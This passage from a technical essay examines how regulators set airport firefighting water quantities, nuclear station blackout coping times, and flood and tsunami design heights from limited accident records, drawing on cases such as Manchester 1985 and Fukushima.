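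In 24 accidents with fire, half of the evacuations took longer than 130 seconds, and one in ten took longer than 325. Manufacturers must show that a full aircraft can empty in 90 seconds, and opponents of faster response have argued that the trucks would therefore arrive after everyone had left. The longer times in real accidents support Hewes's reply that the people in those tests are fit, uninjured and expecting the order to leave, and that no debris blocks their way.

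Accident records give less support to the other times in the inequality. A study of major accidents from 1962 to 2000 found that firefighters arrived within four minutes in only half of 54 cases, although many of the slower responses were to crashes outside the airport. For ground fires, the investigators could establish a control time in just 12 cases. Half of these took more than ten minutes, against the one minute that the standard assumes, and the longest took 70 minutes. Some of the 12 were wrecks already engulfed in flame, so they are a poor measure of what a crew can do at a survivable crash, but 12 cases are also too few to show that one minute is typical. Times are uncertain even for well-known accidents. For the DC-10 that caught fire after an aborted takeoff at Los Angeles in 1978, Hewes gives a response time of less than 30 seconds, while Scheffey and colleagues give 90 seconds.

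### What later accidents show about the quantities

Scheffey and colleagues reviewed 1,230 accidents and incidents from 1992 onward and found 73 in which airport firefighters responded to an actual fire. In 33 of these, all or most of the occupants got out before the firefighters arrived or without their help. In 29, the firefighters helped or may have helped. The other 11 were crashes that were not survivable or in which the response went wrong. Many of the 73 fires were small, including 17 minor engine or landing gear fires, so far fewer than 73 can be used to test a water requirement.

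At major accidents, crews often used far more water than the minimum. At Heathrow in 2008 a Boeing 777 landed short of the runway and leaked fuel that never ignited, and crews still used 79,000 gallons to make foam. A Boeing 747 that crashed in Taiwan in 2000 took 10 to 15 minutes to bring under control and may have required 40,000. These totals include resupply from hydrants and hours of work after the danger to occupants had passed, so Scheffey and colleagues estimated how much of the water went into the initial attack:

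| Accident | Time to control or put out the ground fire | Estimated water for initial attack (gallons) | Total used (gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 1978 | 1 minute | 750 | 7,800 |
| Detroit, 1990 | 3 minutes | 7,200 | 10,000 |
| Los Angeles, 1991 | 1 minute | 2,400 | 17,000 |

They concluded that the water used for initial control generally stayed within the required amounts, and they found no reason in the accidents to increase those amounts substantially. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because nobody metered the initial attack in these accidents. The figures are the flow rate of the trucks multiplied by the reported time, and the rate for Detroit and for Los Angeles in 1991 is a deliberately high assumption. The Detroit estimate of 7,200 gallons is slightly above the 7,070 gallons that NFPA 403 now allots to *Q*1 and *Q*2 at a category 9 airport, but the first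 vehicle there was a small pumper, so actual use in those three minutes was probably well below the estimate.

Scheffey and colleagues calculated the water requirement without using accident history, by modeling the heat from a fuel fire of unlimited size beside a 240-foot aircraft. If the first truck arrived in two minutes, crews would need 7,730 gallons to keep the cabin from igniting and then protect people outside. That is more than the 7,070 gallons of *Q*1 and *Q*2 and well above the FAA's 6,000. They nevertheless advised against changing NFPA 403, reasoning that their assumptions were conservative and that the existing quantities had been enough in past accidents. The decision therefore rested on the accident record, which has the limits already described.

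Oddly, the model also calls for more water when the response is faster. Firefighters who arrive after two minutes can still save the cabin if the edge of the fire began at least 12 meters away. If they arrive after three minutes, it must have begun at least 16 meters away, which leaves a smaller area to put out and so requires less foam. The slower service needs less water only because it arrives too late to save aircraft with fires that began between 12 and 16 meters away. For a fire within three meters of the fuselage, the model predicts success only if help arrives in under a minute and a half.

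### Manchester, 1985

On August 22, 1985, the left engine of a British Airtours Boeing 737 failed during takeoff at Manchester, England. The pilot stopped with the engine trailing flames, and fuel pooled and burned beneath the aircraft. The first fire vehicle arrived within 25 seconds and others followed quickly. The airport had equipment for category 8, two categories above what a 737 requires, and crews soon put out the pool fire. Of the 137 people aboard, 55 died.

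The fire was not especially large. About 650 gallons of fuel spilled, much of it while the aircraft was slowing down. But the wind pushed the flames against and under the fuselage, as in Geyer's upwind tests. Investigators estimated that fire penetrated the fuselage within 20 seconds and the cabin wall within one minute. Toxic fumes then spread through the cabin, and most of the victims were near the rear, next to the fire. When the FAA tried to reproduce the burn-through in a test, flames entered the cabin after about a minute.

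In the inequality, *T*B was about one minute instead of three. If control takes a minute, that leaves no time for the trucks to arrive, and a larger tank would not have helped. The investigators concluded that the crews had fought the pool fire as well as conventional methods allowed, and that a prompt, massive application of foam is not enough. They recommended better ways to fight fire inside the cabin.

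Regulators have since found more room for improvement in lengthening *T*B than in adding water. A 2003 FAA rule requires insulation in newly built larger airliners to resist flames from outside, which the agency expects to give people in an intact fuselage another four minutes. After the 1988 accident at Dallas/Fort Worth, investigators estimated that fire-resistant layers in the seats had kept the cabin survivable for 4 minutes 20 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 50 seconds without them. The first trucks took about 4 minutes 20 seconds to arrive.

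Getting water into the cabin has proved harder. One approach uses a nozzle on a long boom that pierces the fuselage. A study of past accidents estimated that these nozzles could save about 12 lives a year worldwide, but Scheffey and colleagues found only one clear success in the first four reported uses.

### The minimums in force and the newest aircraft

The three bodies start from the same fires and arrive at very different quantities. These are the minimums, in US gallons of water for film-forming foam, that Scheffey and colleagues compared in 2012, using NFPA 403 as of 2009 and ICAO's standards as of 2004:

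| Category | Example | NFPA 403 | ICAO | FAA legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Airbus A320 | 3,740 | 2,070 | 1,500 |
| 8 | Airbus A300 | 7,780 | 4,810 | 4,000 |
| 9 | Boeing 747-200 | 9,570 | 6,420 | 6,000 |
| 10 | Airbus A380 | 14,260 | 8,530 | 6,000 |

ICAO's figures are lower than the NFPA's because ICAO has no *Q*3 and uses the average aircraft length in each category instead of the longest. The difference between ICAO's figures and the FAA's has no documented explanation. Scheffey and colleagues noticed that the FAA's 6,000 gallons is almost exactly the foam needed to cover an area equal to a large aircraft's length times its wingspan, and that 3,000 gallons for category 7 is also close, but they found no record that anyone had calculated the quantities that way. In 2004 the FAA's advisory group agreed unanimously that the legal quantities were inappropriate, and most members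 preferred the NFPA's figures. The FAA accepts the NFPA's figures as a way to comply but does not require them. Many airports carry more than the law requires. In a 1991 survey, ten airports with a legal minimum of 4,000 gallons carried an average of 9,429.

The FAA also lets an airport drop to the next lower group if its largest aircraft average fewer than five departures a day. An airport with four daily A320 departures could therefore need only 500 pounds of dry powder, or 450 pounds of another powder with 100 gallons of foam solution. Scheffey and colleagues object that a fire is equally dangerous however often aircraft fly. That is true of each fire, but an airport with fewer flights should expect fewer fires. The concession is best understood as a judgment about cost, and it gives passengers at quiet airports less protection in the same accident.

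ICAO still used the critical area in its manual as amended in January 2023. The manual's main change to extinguishing agents was a new grade of foam, level C. ICAO specifies less water for better foam. In its 2004 standards, a category 8 airport needed 27,300 liters of water with level A foam and 18,200 with level B.

Composite airframes fit the old calculation less well. Aluminum melts, while the carbon-fiber skin of aircraft such as the Boeing 787 resists burn-through for longer but can burn or smolder. When the FAA tested a panel thought to resemble the 787's skin, the panel did not ignite on the inside for six and a half minutes, though smoke appeared within one minute. US Navy crews who burned composite wing panels had to spray them with foam for three minutes or more to stop the smoldering. For a fire involving a quarter of a 787's fuselage, Scheffey and colleagues calculated a water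 demand of about 800 gallons under one set of assumptions and 11,000 under another. The higher figure exceeds the entire category 8 requirement. Boeing told them that its material does not sustain combustion, but they had no test data to confirm it.

In January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350, a composite airliner, struck a Coast Guard aircraft on a runway at Tokyo's Haneda airport. All 379 people on the A350 escaped in an evacuation that took more than ten minutes, but five of the six on the smaller aircraft died. The A350 burned for hours and was a total loss. Its cabin stayed survivable far longer than Lindemann's three minutes, which fits the tests of composite skin, and the long fire fits the Navy's experience that such material is hard to put out. One accident is not enough to separate the effect of the airframe from the effects of the wind, the crew and the position of the fire.

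## How long a reactor must survive without power, set from outage records

The water minimums for reactors and airports came from fires, but the NRC had no comparable accident to measure for the loss of all electric power. A few US plants had lost the grid and their emergency generators at the same time, but their operators restored power quickly and nothing serious followed. NRC staff therefore combined two larger records, one of plants losing outside power and one of diesel generators failing to start or run, to estimate how often a blackout would outlast a plant's ability to cool its reactor. They then set coping times that would keep this rare, which are four or eight hours for most plants.

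### Why a reactor needs power after it shuts down

Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is about 6 percent of full power at first and about 1 percent four hours later, which is still some 30 megawatts in a large reactor. The pumps that normally remove this heat run on alternating current, which comes from the grid or, if the grid connection fails, from on-site diesel generators. These generators must be ready to take the load within about ten seconds. The loss of both sources is called a station blackout.

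A few systems still work. At a pressurized water reactor, a pump driven by the plant's own steam can feed water to the steam generators, where the reactor's heat boils it, and operators vent the steam to the air. Batteries power the instruments and controls. Many boiling water reactors also have steam-driven pumps, but store the heat in a pool of water inside the containment. These systems can run only until the batteries, the stored water or the compressed air that moves some valves runs out, or the equipment rooms get too hot.

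The NRC published its main technical study of the problem, Baranowsky's *Evaluation of Station Blackout Accidents at Nuclear Power Plants*, in June 1988. According to the study, if the steam-driven pump never starts, the water falls below the top of the core after about 45 minutes in one make of pressurized water reactor and about an hour and 40 minutes in the other two. If the pump runs for six hours and then stops, the core is uncovered at about nine hours and melts through the reactor vessel about two hours later. Once the pump stops, the water lasts longer than it would have at the start because decay heat has fallen.

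### From safety issue to rule

The Reactor Safety Study, an early calculation of the risk of reactor accidents, found in 1975 that blackouts could contribute substantially to the total risk at one of the two plants it examined. Diesel generators were also failing in routine tests, and several plants had lost grid power completely. In 1979 the NRC designated station blackout, the loss of both grid and on-site power, an "unresolved safety issue". Its design criteria required each source to be reliable but did not explicitly address the loss of both.

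Before there was a general rule, a licensing appeal board ruled that the second reactor at St. Lucie, Florida, must be able to withstand a total loss of alternating current. The board estimated the chance of such a loss there at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per year, which it considered too likely to ignore. The Commission upheld the ruling but declined to extend it to other plants. It proposed a general rule in March 1986 and adopted it in 1988 as section 50.63 of the federal reactor regulations.

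### What the outage record contained

The staff collected 64 cases through 1985 in which a US nuclear site lost all offsite power. The utilities' reports did not reliably show how long these losses lasted. One utility reported restoring offsite power in six hours, but that was the time it took to restore every line. The first line was back after eight minutes, which ended the total loss. At other plants the grid was available again, but operators waited to reconnect because the diesels were running. Staff from the NRC and Oak Ridge National Laboratory worked with two engineering and industry bodies, which contacted utility engineers to find out what had happened and when.

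Baranowsky sorted the losses by cause into three categories. Plant-centered losses begin with failed equipment, a design fault or human error at the site. Grid losses begin in the wider network. Severe weather losses include only those caused by storms that also delayed the return of power, so a loss from a lightning strike that operators could quickly work around falls into one of the other two categories.

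| Cause | Losses | Lasting half an hour or more | Losses per site-year | Median duration (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-centered | 46 | 15 | 0.087 | 0.3 |
| Grid | 12 | 7 | 0.018 | 0.6 |
| Severe weather | 6 | 6 | 0.009 | 4.5 |
| Total | 64 | 28 | 0.114 | 0.6 |

The staff divided the grid and weather losses by all 664 site-years. They left out plant-centered losses that occurred while a reactor was shut down, so they divided the remaining 46 by only the 527 site-years in which reactors were running.

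A typical loss was therefore short and began at the plant itself. A coping time of several hours depends on the rare long losses, and only five of the 64 are listed as lasting more than four hours. Storms caused three of them. One was the 1977 New York blackout, which cut off the Indian Point plant for six and a half hours, and the other was a 1978 fault at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, that lasted almost six hours. The staff dropped Calvert Cliffs from the analysis of durations because it distorted the statistics and the design flaw behind it no longer existed. That choice is defensible, but with so few long outages, excluding even one can affect the result.

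The grid losses were also unrepresentative. Eight of the 12 occurred at two sites on Florida Power and Light's network. Without them, the frequency of grid losses falls from 0.018 to 0.006 per site-year. The staff therefore sorted sites by the reliability of their own grids instead of applying one national figure.

### From a list of outages to a curve

For each cause, the staff fitted a curve for the frequency of losses that last at least *t* hours. They used a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve that engineers often use for times to failure or repair:

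λ(*t*) = λ₀ × exp(−*a* × *t*^*b*)

λ₀ is the frequency of all losses from that cause, and *a* and *b* are constants chosen to fit the recorded durations. This is an exceedance curve of the kind that a return period comes from. For weather, six storms determine the whole shape. They lasted 1.75, 2.67, 4, 5, 5.5 and 8.9 hours, so the true median is 4.5 hours, but the fitted curve has a median of 3.5. The curve is off by an hour in just the range where the staff had to choose between four hours and eight.

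Six storms are also far too few to estimate separately how often each site loses power to weather. The staff assumed that the frequency at a site is proportional to how much of each kind of weather it gets. Snow and ice caused three of the losses. Dividing three by the total inches of snow that had fallen on US nuclear sites during their operation gave 0.00013 losses per inch. A site with 40 inches of snow a year should then lose power to snowstorms about 0.005 times a year, or once in 190 years. The staff used similar factors for tornadoes, high winds and salt spray from coastal storms.

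The records contain no total loss for two of these factors, the one for high winds without salt spray and the one for tornadoes at sites whose power lines leave in several directions. For these, the staff used a standard statistical allowance for events that have not yet happened, equivalent to about 0.7 of a loss. No recorded storm had wrecked all of a plant's lines or switching equipment, so for winds above about 125 miles per hour the staff used the frequency of the storm itself as the frequency of the loss and assumed that nobody would restore power within 24 hours.

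Adding the plant, grid, severe weather and extreme weather curves gives the frequency of power losses lasting at least *t* hours at a particular kind of site. For losses longer than a few hours, weather accounts for most of the total.

### From outages to blackouts

A loss of offsite power becomes a station blackout only if the diesels fail too. The yearly chance of a blackout that lasts at least *t* hours is roughly the frequency of losses that long, multiplied by the probability that no diesel works. Baranowsky gives a typical value of 0.001 for a plant with two diesels, either of which is enough. With the average frequencies from the record, the multiplication gives:

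| Duration of the loss | Losses per site-year | Blackouts per site-year |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.114 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| At least half an hour | 0.048 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| More than three hours | 0.011 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last row uses the finding that operators restored power within three hours in 90 percent of outages. The calculation assumes that nobody repairs a diesel during the blackout, which is reasonable for short blackouts because the median repair took eight hours. It also leaves out site-specific hazards and diesels that start but later stop, both of which the staff included in their full model.

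The value of 0.001 is higher than the failure rate of a single diesel would suggest. If each diesel fails one time in 40 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 1,600. In an Oak Ridge analysis of 18 plants, those with two diesels lost both between one time in 900 and one time in 150. Some of their diesels were less reliable, but a single cause, such as a bad maintenance procedure or a shared cooling water valve, can also disable two diesels at once. The staff counted 22 such common cause failures from 1976 through 1985.

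Tests may also overstate the reliability of emergency diesel generators. In data from 45 plants for 1976 to 1980, the generators failed in 253 of 13,665 tests, or 1.9 percent, but in five of 100 actual losses of offsite power. With only five failures, the true rate in real losses could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. Rubin acknowledges in *Regulatory/Backfit Analysis for the Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-44, Station Blackout* that the failure rate was higher in real demands and that using it would raise the estimated risk slightly. The NRC staff relied mainly on tests because no single plant had enough real demands to measure its own generators' reliability.

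Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the event that cuts off grid power does not affect the diesels. Baranowsky argues that this holds for storms and earthquakes no worse than the plant's design basis, because the diesels should survive them. No US plant had lost offsite power to an earthquake, and the blackout estimates exclude earthquakes. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and the tsunami it caused disabled both the grid supply and the diesels, and the resulting blackout lasted far longer than any coping time discussed here.

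### From four factors to a number of hours

The rule requires each plant to withstand a blackout for a time that depends on four factors: how many spare emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often it is expected to lose offsite power, and how long restoring that power will probably take. The rule doesn't give this time in hours, but the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.155 converts the factors into hours. The guide sorts plants into four groups by their emergency generators (A to D) and three by their offsite power (P1 to P3, from best to worst).

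| Emergency generators | Highest failure rate per diesel | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: such as three, one needed | 0.025 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| B: such as four, two needed | 0.025 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C: such as two, one needed | 0.025 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| | 0.05 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| D: such as three, two needed | 0.025 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Rubin works through the requirement for one plant. The plant has two diesels and needs one of them, so it is in group C. All its offsite power comes through one switchyard, with a single alternate circuit. Severe weather is expected to cut offsite power 0.005 times a year, which is the figure for 40 inches of snow, and the plant has no special means of restoring it within two hours of a storm. Winds above 125 miles per hour are expected at the site 0.002 times a year. The guide's tables put a plant with these characteristics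 in P2. If each diesel fails no more than 2.5 percent of the time, the plant must be able to survive four hours without power. If the rate is between 2.5 and 5 percent, it must be able to survive eight. Above 5 percent, the owner should improve the diesels, with no option of a longer coping time instead.

The steps in this table are coarse. The weather groups differ in frequency by a factor of about three, and a small change in the estimate for a site near a boundary could double its coping time. Owners may propose a different duration if they can justify it, for example with a cost-benefit analysis.

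### Why four hours was enough for most plants

The NRC staff wanted station blackout to account for only a small part of the total risk of core damage. Baranowsky concludes that plants could keep the frequency of core damage from blackouts to about one in 100,000 per reactor-year (10⁻⁵) or lower if they could cope for two to four hours, perhaps eight, and their diesels worked at least 95 percent of the time. Other risk studies put the typical frequency of core damage from all causes at 6 to 8 × 10⁻⁵. Rubin estimates that the rule would cut the average frequency of core damage from blackouts from 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. For 125 reactors over 25 years, that would lower the chance of a blackout causing at least one core damage accident from about one in eight to one in 20.

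These estimates assume that every plant could already cope for two hours without power, but few owners had checked. Baranowsky notes that very little work had been done on how cooling systems would perform during a long loss of power.

The staff also had to show that each improvement was worth its cost, because a rule on "backfits" restricts new requirements for plants that already have a license. They measured the benefit in person-rems, the radiation dose summed over everyone exposed, and compared costs with a value of $1,000 per person-rem. An average blackout accident would expose people within 50 miles to about 2 million person-rems. For a plant like the one in the example, with good diesels, the published estimates lead to the following figures:

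| Coping time (hours) | Core damage per reactor-year | Dose avoided by the increase, over 25 years (person-rems) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | – | – |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,050 | $1,050,000 |
| 8 | 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 600 | $600,000 |

Rubin gives the frequencies for two and four hours. The eight-hour frequency comes from Baranowsky, whose calculations for similar plants show a further reduction of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ when cooling lasts eight hours. The doses and values follow by multiplication.

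Every plant had to spend about $350,000 on an assessment, procedures and training, and Rubin expected most to reach four hours without major new equipment, so the increase from two hours to four was clearly worthwhile. The equipment for eight hours, mostly larger batteries, cost about $700,000, slightly more than its benefit in the table. For a plant whose diesels fail 5 percent of the time, going from four to eight hours lowers the risk by 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, a benefit worth $950,000, so the equipment is worth buying. Both results match the guide's table, although the staff did not publish a separate calculation for each entry.

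The values above, however, leave out the cost of cleaning up the plant and buying replacement power after an accident. Including these costs adds roughly $175,000 to the benefit of going from four hours to eight, enough to make eight hours worthwhile for the plant with good diesels too. The consequences of an accident also range from 0.5 to 9 million person-rems depending on the reactor's size and the surrounding population, but neither factor affects a plant's coping time under the guide. By the NRC's valuation, eight hours would be easy to justify near a large city and hard to justify in a remote area.

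Rubin estimates that the rule would cost the industry $60 million for 100 reactors and avoid about 145,000 person-rems, or 2,400 person-rems per million dollars. At $1,000 per person-rem, a measure needs to avoid at least 1,000 person-rems per million dollars to justify its cost. The rule passed on the best estimate and on the optimistic estimate of 5,000, but not on the pessimistic estimate of 700.

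The uncertainty in the accident frequencies is even wider. Baranowsky puts the bounds for typical accident sequences at a factor of 5 to 20 above and below the median, whereas doubling the coping time changes the frequency by a factor of two or three. The comparison between four and eight hours is more reliable than either frequency, because an error in, say, the diesel failure rate affects both estimates alike. The dollar values, however, depend on both frequencies.

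Based on the same figures, the staff rejected a single coping time for all plants. Requiring four hours everywhere would have left blackouts a significant source of risk at some plants, and requiring eight would have made others spend money for little benefit. For example, a plant with three diesels that needs only one has a core damage frequency of 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ with four hours. The staff also considered requiring another diesel or another cooling system that works without alternating current, but either would have cost $10 million to $30 million per plant.

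The industry's trade group for regulatory matters proposed a voluntary program in 1986. Plants in the eight-hour category would reduce their risk, and every plant would adopt blackout procedures, but none would have to show that it could cope for any particular time. Rubin calculated that applying the rule to the remaining plants would still avoid about 1,500 person-rems per million dollars, and the NRC went ahead with the rule.

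### From hours to stored water

The steam-driven pump needs clean water, usually from the condensate storage tank. Owners normally sized this tank to cool the reactor until another system could take over, but that system needs alternating current, so in a blackout the tank must last for the whole coping time.

The decay heat determines how much water is needed. A reactor with a thermal output of 2,700 megawatts, about the size of those at Calvert Cliffs, produces decay heat averaging about 1.3 percent of full power over the first four hours after shutdown. Each kilogram of water that enters at about 40°C and leaves as steam carries away about 2.6 megajoules.

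- Average decay heat: 2,700 × 0.013 = about 35 megawatts
- Heat released in four hours: 35 × 14,400 seconds = about 505,000 megajoules
- Water boiled off: 505,000 / 2.6 = about 194,000 kilograms, or 51,000 gallons

Over eight hours the average falls to about 1.1 percent, and the same calculation gives 87,000 gallons. Doubling the coping time increases the water needed by only about 70 percent. These are rough minimums, because operators would need more water to cool the reactor down and make up for any leaks.

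The number of hours a reactor must survive without power depends on outage records, diesel tests and a judgment about cost. Once someone has chosen the hours, physics determines almost all of the water volume the plant needs. Water is one of the cheaper things to add. Rubin estimates $80,000 for more condensate storage at an eight-hour plant, compared with $500,000 for more battery capacity.

A full tank is not enough if the reactor leaks. The seals around the shafts of the main coolant pumps also need cooling, which they lose in a blackout. The analysts who calculated the accident frequencies assumed that each pump would then leak about 20 gallons a minute. If each pump leaked more than 100 gallons a minute, the core could be uncovered within a few hours even with the steam-driven pump running, and a plant with no other way to replace the lost water could not reach its coping time. The NRC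 was still studying the seals when it adopted the rule.

### How the causes have changed

The rule depends on future outages resembling those up to 1985. Rubin noted that utilities were fixing problems with the grid, which should make it more reliable, but were also building fewer plants and sending more power between regions, which puts more strain on transmission lines. The staff assumed that the two effects would roughly cancel and used the past frequencies, with some allowance for a decline in plant-centered losses.

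An NRC review in 2003 found that the rule had been effective at a reasonable cost. Two years later, NRC and Idaho National Laboratory analysts reexamined outage data from 1986 to 2004 and found that losses of offsite power had become less frequent while reactors were running, but lasted longer. Duration matters more in setting a coping time, because losing power half as often doesn't help a plant if the remaining outages are the long ones.

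Weather has since become the main concern. It caused 45 percent of losses of offsite power in 2007–2021, up from 20 percent in the previous 20 years. The share was 9 percent (six of 64) in the record behind the rule, but that figure is not directly comparable because the staff counted milder weather under other causes.

The share of losses caused by weather could have risen from 20 to 45 percent with no increase in the frequency of weather losses, if utilities eliminated enough of the others to cut total losses by a little more than half. In that case plants would be safer than before, with fewer short outages and the same number of long ones. If weather losses have become more frequent, the coping times are too short for the risk the NRC intended to accept. Telling these cases apart requires the number of losses and the exposure in each period, as well as the percentages.

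In both cases, a typical loss now lasts longer. In the original record, three of the six weather losses lasted more than four hours, compared with two of the 58 others. If those proportions still hold, raising weather's share of losses to 45 percent raises the share lasting more than four hours from 8 percent to about 24 percent. This probably overstates the change, since the recent weather category may include milder storms, but it shows how strongly the result depends on a few old outages.

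The guide can account for part of the change. A site's weather group depends on snowfall and storm data from nearby weather stations, so new data could move a plant into a group with a longer coping time. However, the factors used to estimate power losses from snow and wind come from losses recorded through 1985.

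## Designing for the worst event on record

The NRC staff could use 64 outages to estimate how often a blackout would last longer than four or eight hours. Engineers who design against floods often have only a few decades of measurements at the site, and no event close to the one they fear. Many start from the largest event on record and add a margin. Dam designers do this, and so did the engineers who set the design tsunami height for Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The wave that struck the plant in March 2011 was more than twice that height.

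### Floods and dam spillways

A spillway lets floodwater pass a dam safely. If it is too small, water runs over the top and can wash away an earth embankment, so the designer has to choose the largest flow that the spillway must carry. The gauge on the river may have missed every great flood, so hydrologists borrow data from neighboring rivers. They plot the largest flood on each river in a region against the area that drains into it, then draw a line above all the points, called an envelope curve. The French hydrologists Francou and Rodier proposed a common form for this curve in 1967:

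*Q* = 10⁶ × (*A* / 10⁸)^(1 − *K*/10)

The curve relates *Q*, the peak flow in cubic meters per second, to *A*, the drainage area in square kilometers, and *K*, which is higher where floods are more severe. If *K* is 5, a river that drains 1,000 square kilometers gets a flow of about 3,160. With a 50 percent margin, the spillway must carry 4,740. Suppose a storm causes a flood with a *K* of 5.5 on a river nearby. The curve for 1,000 square kilometers rises to about 5,620, and the spillway is now too small, although its own river has not flooded. The curve can only rise as the record grows. It also has no exceedance probability, so the designer cannot tell whether 50 percent is a generous margin.

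For large dams above towns, engineers usually calculate a probable maximum flood, the flood from the worst combination of weather and ground conditions they consider reasonably possible. They take a severe storm from the region's record, move it over the dam's catchment, and increase its rainfall to match the most moisture the air there could hold. In an invented example, a storm drops 400 millimeters of rain in a day from air that holds 50 millimeters of water. If the air over the catchment could hold 65, the engineers multiply the rainfall by 1.3, which gives 520 millimeters. Over 1,000 square kilometers, if 80 percent of the rain runs off and the flood rises and falls evenly over 36 hours, the peak flow is about 6,400 cubic meters per second. Without the adjustment, it would be about 4,900.

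The margin in this calculation has a physical basis, unlike a flat 50 percent. But the result still depends on which storms are in the record and how far the engineers are willing to move them. The dispute at Fukushima was also about moving a recorded event to a place where nobody had seen one.

### How the design height changed

The heights in this table come from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014). The council, part of the US National Academies and unrelated to the NRC, took the estimates from the accident report and a briefing by the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Heights are in meters above the tidal datum at the nearby port of Onahama.

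| Date | Basis | Wave height at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | Wave from the 1960 Chile earthquake | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 |
| 2007 | Fukushima Prefecture's disaster plan | about 5.0 |
| 2008 | Trial calculation, magnitude 8.2 earthquake | 8.4–10.2 (flood level 13.7–15.7) |
| 2008 | Trial calculation, model of the 869 tsunami | 8.7–9.2 |
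| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer tide and seabed data | 6.1 |
| March 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 13 (flood level 15.5) |

The flood level is how high the water reaches on land, where it can pile up against slopes and buildings. Estimates of the 2011 wave's height vary with where it was measured. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) gives a height of more than 14 meters.

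The 1960 Chile earthquake had a magnitude of 9.5, the largest ever recorded, and its tsunami crossed the Pacific. Engineers in the 1960s commonly took the largest past wave as the expected maximum, and they designed protective walls along Japan's eastern coast for the Chile tsunami. TEPCO gave its height as 3.122 meters, although the council notes that millimeters are not significant for a tsunami.

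The margin depended on the elevation of each piece of equipment. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 meters above the datum, almost 7 meters higher than the design wave. The seawater pumps, which carry the reactors' heat to the ocean, were at 4 meters, a margin of less than one meter. The emergency diesel generators for Units 1 to 5 were at 2 meters, in the lower levels of buildings, so they would stay dry only if water did not reach the doors.

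In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a more systematic method. The society's engineers used historical earthquakes and tsunamis to build standard models of the faults along the coast. They then varied the main features of each fault in computer simulations until they had a "design tsunami" higher than any historical tsunami, recorded or calculated. The margin came from this variation, not from a fixed percentage. According to the society, both the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the NRC later cited the method in their reports.

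At Fukushima Daiichi the new method gave a tsunami height of 5.7 meters, 1.7 meters above the pumps, so TEPCO raised pumps. But the method included no tsunami source directly off Fukushima Prefecture because, as Nuclear Engineering International reports, data on past tsunamis there were lacking. The engineers had varied each fault's features but had not moved a large earthquake from one part of the ocean trench to another. The Greenpeace report *후쿠시마의 교훈* ("Lessons from Fukushima") quotes a finding that TEPCO reassessed the height voluntarily and that the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator at the time, never reviewed the result.

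### Evidence of a larger wave

In 869 the Jogan tsunami flooded the coast north of the plant. Before 2011, researchers generally considered it the largest in the history of northeast Japan. No one measured its height, but it left layers of sand inland. In 2001 Minoura and colleagues concluded that such waves might recur every 800 to 1,100 years. That frequency is about ten times the minimum for a design basis event in the NRC's 2026 proposal.

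After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, TEPCO searched for sand layers near the plant. It found deposits to the north, at elevations between 0.5 and 4 meters, and none to the south. Sand gives only a lower limit on the height of the water that carried it, so a deposit at 4 meters does not show that the water stayed below the design height of 5.7 meters. The lack of deposits to the south is also weak evidence, since erosion and farming can destroy a thin layer in eleven centuries.

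TEPCO made its two trial calculations in 2008. One used a published model of the 869 tsunami. The other followed a 2002 conclusion by the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench. The civil engineers' method had left out this possibility, and including it raised the estimated flood level at the southern end of the site to as much as 15.7 meters. The actual flood level in 2011 was 15.5 meters.

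The close match was partly luck. On the scale that seismologists now use, the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck released roughly 16 times as much energy as the magnitude 8.2 earthquake TEPCO had assumed. The calculation also underestimated the wave height at the shore, giving 8.4 to 10.2 meters when the actual height was about 13 meters.

TEPCO staff later gave the council three reasons for not acting on these results. There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima. Neither the civil engineers nor government agencies thought that a large tsunami could start there. And nobody had established the source of the 869 wave, so TEPCO wanted more surveys. In 2009 TEPCO and other plant operators asked the civil engineers to review their method, and the review would take until 2012 or 2013. That year a senior geologist also warned a government committee about waves like the one in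 869.

TEPCO responded to other new information. In 2009 it raised the seawater pumps again because newer tide and seabed data had increased the official estimate of tsunami height by 0.4 meters, but it did not act on a calculation 4 meters higher than that estimate. After an earthquake in 2007 affected another of its plants, it gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency center and a fire suppression system that could also put water into the reactors. Both helped the operators in 2011. The council found it "puzzling" that the company showed no similar urgency about tsunamis. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee reported that in September 2009 TEPCO had told NISA its estimated wave heights for the 869 tsunami. TEPCO's own chronology also lists an explanation to NISA in March 2011, the month of the accident.

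### Did the method fail, or its use?

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which published the 2002 method, has accepted part of the blame. It wrote that the engineers must face the fact that they "were unable to estimate the scale" of the earthquake and tsunami. If the knowledge to do so did not exist, the fault was in using a short record as an upper limit.

The science of the time supports this view to some extent. When construction began in 1967, geologists were only starting to accept plate tectonics, and readings on the scale they used for large earthquakes stopped rising near magnitude 8. The 2011 earthquake would have measured 8.2 on that scale, so past earthquakes may have been larger than their listed magnitudes. Japan's hazard maps also divided the northeast into separate zones and did not consider a rupture spanning more than one.

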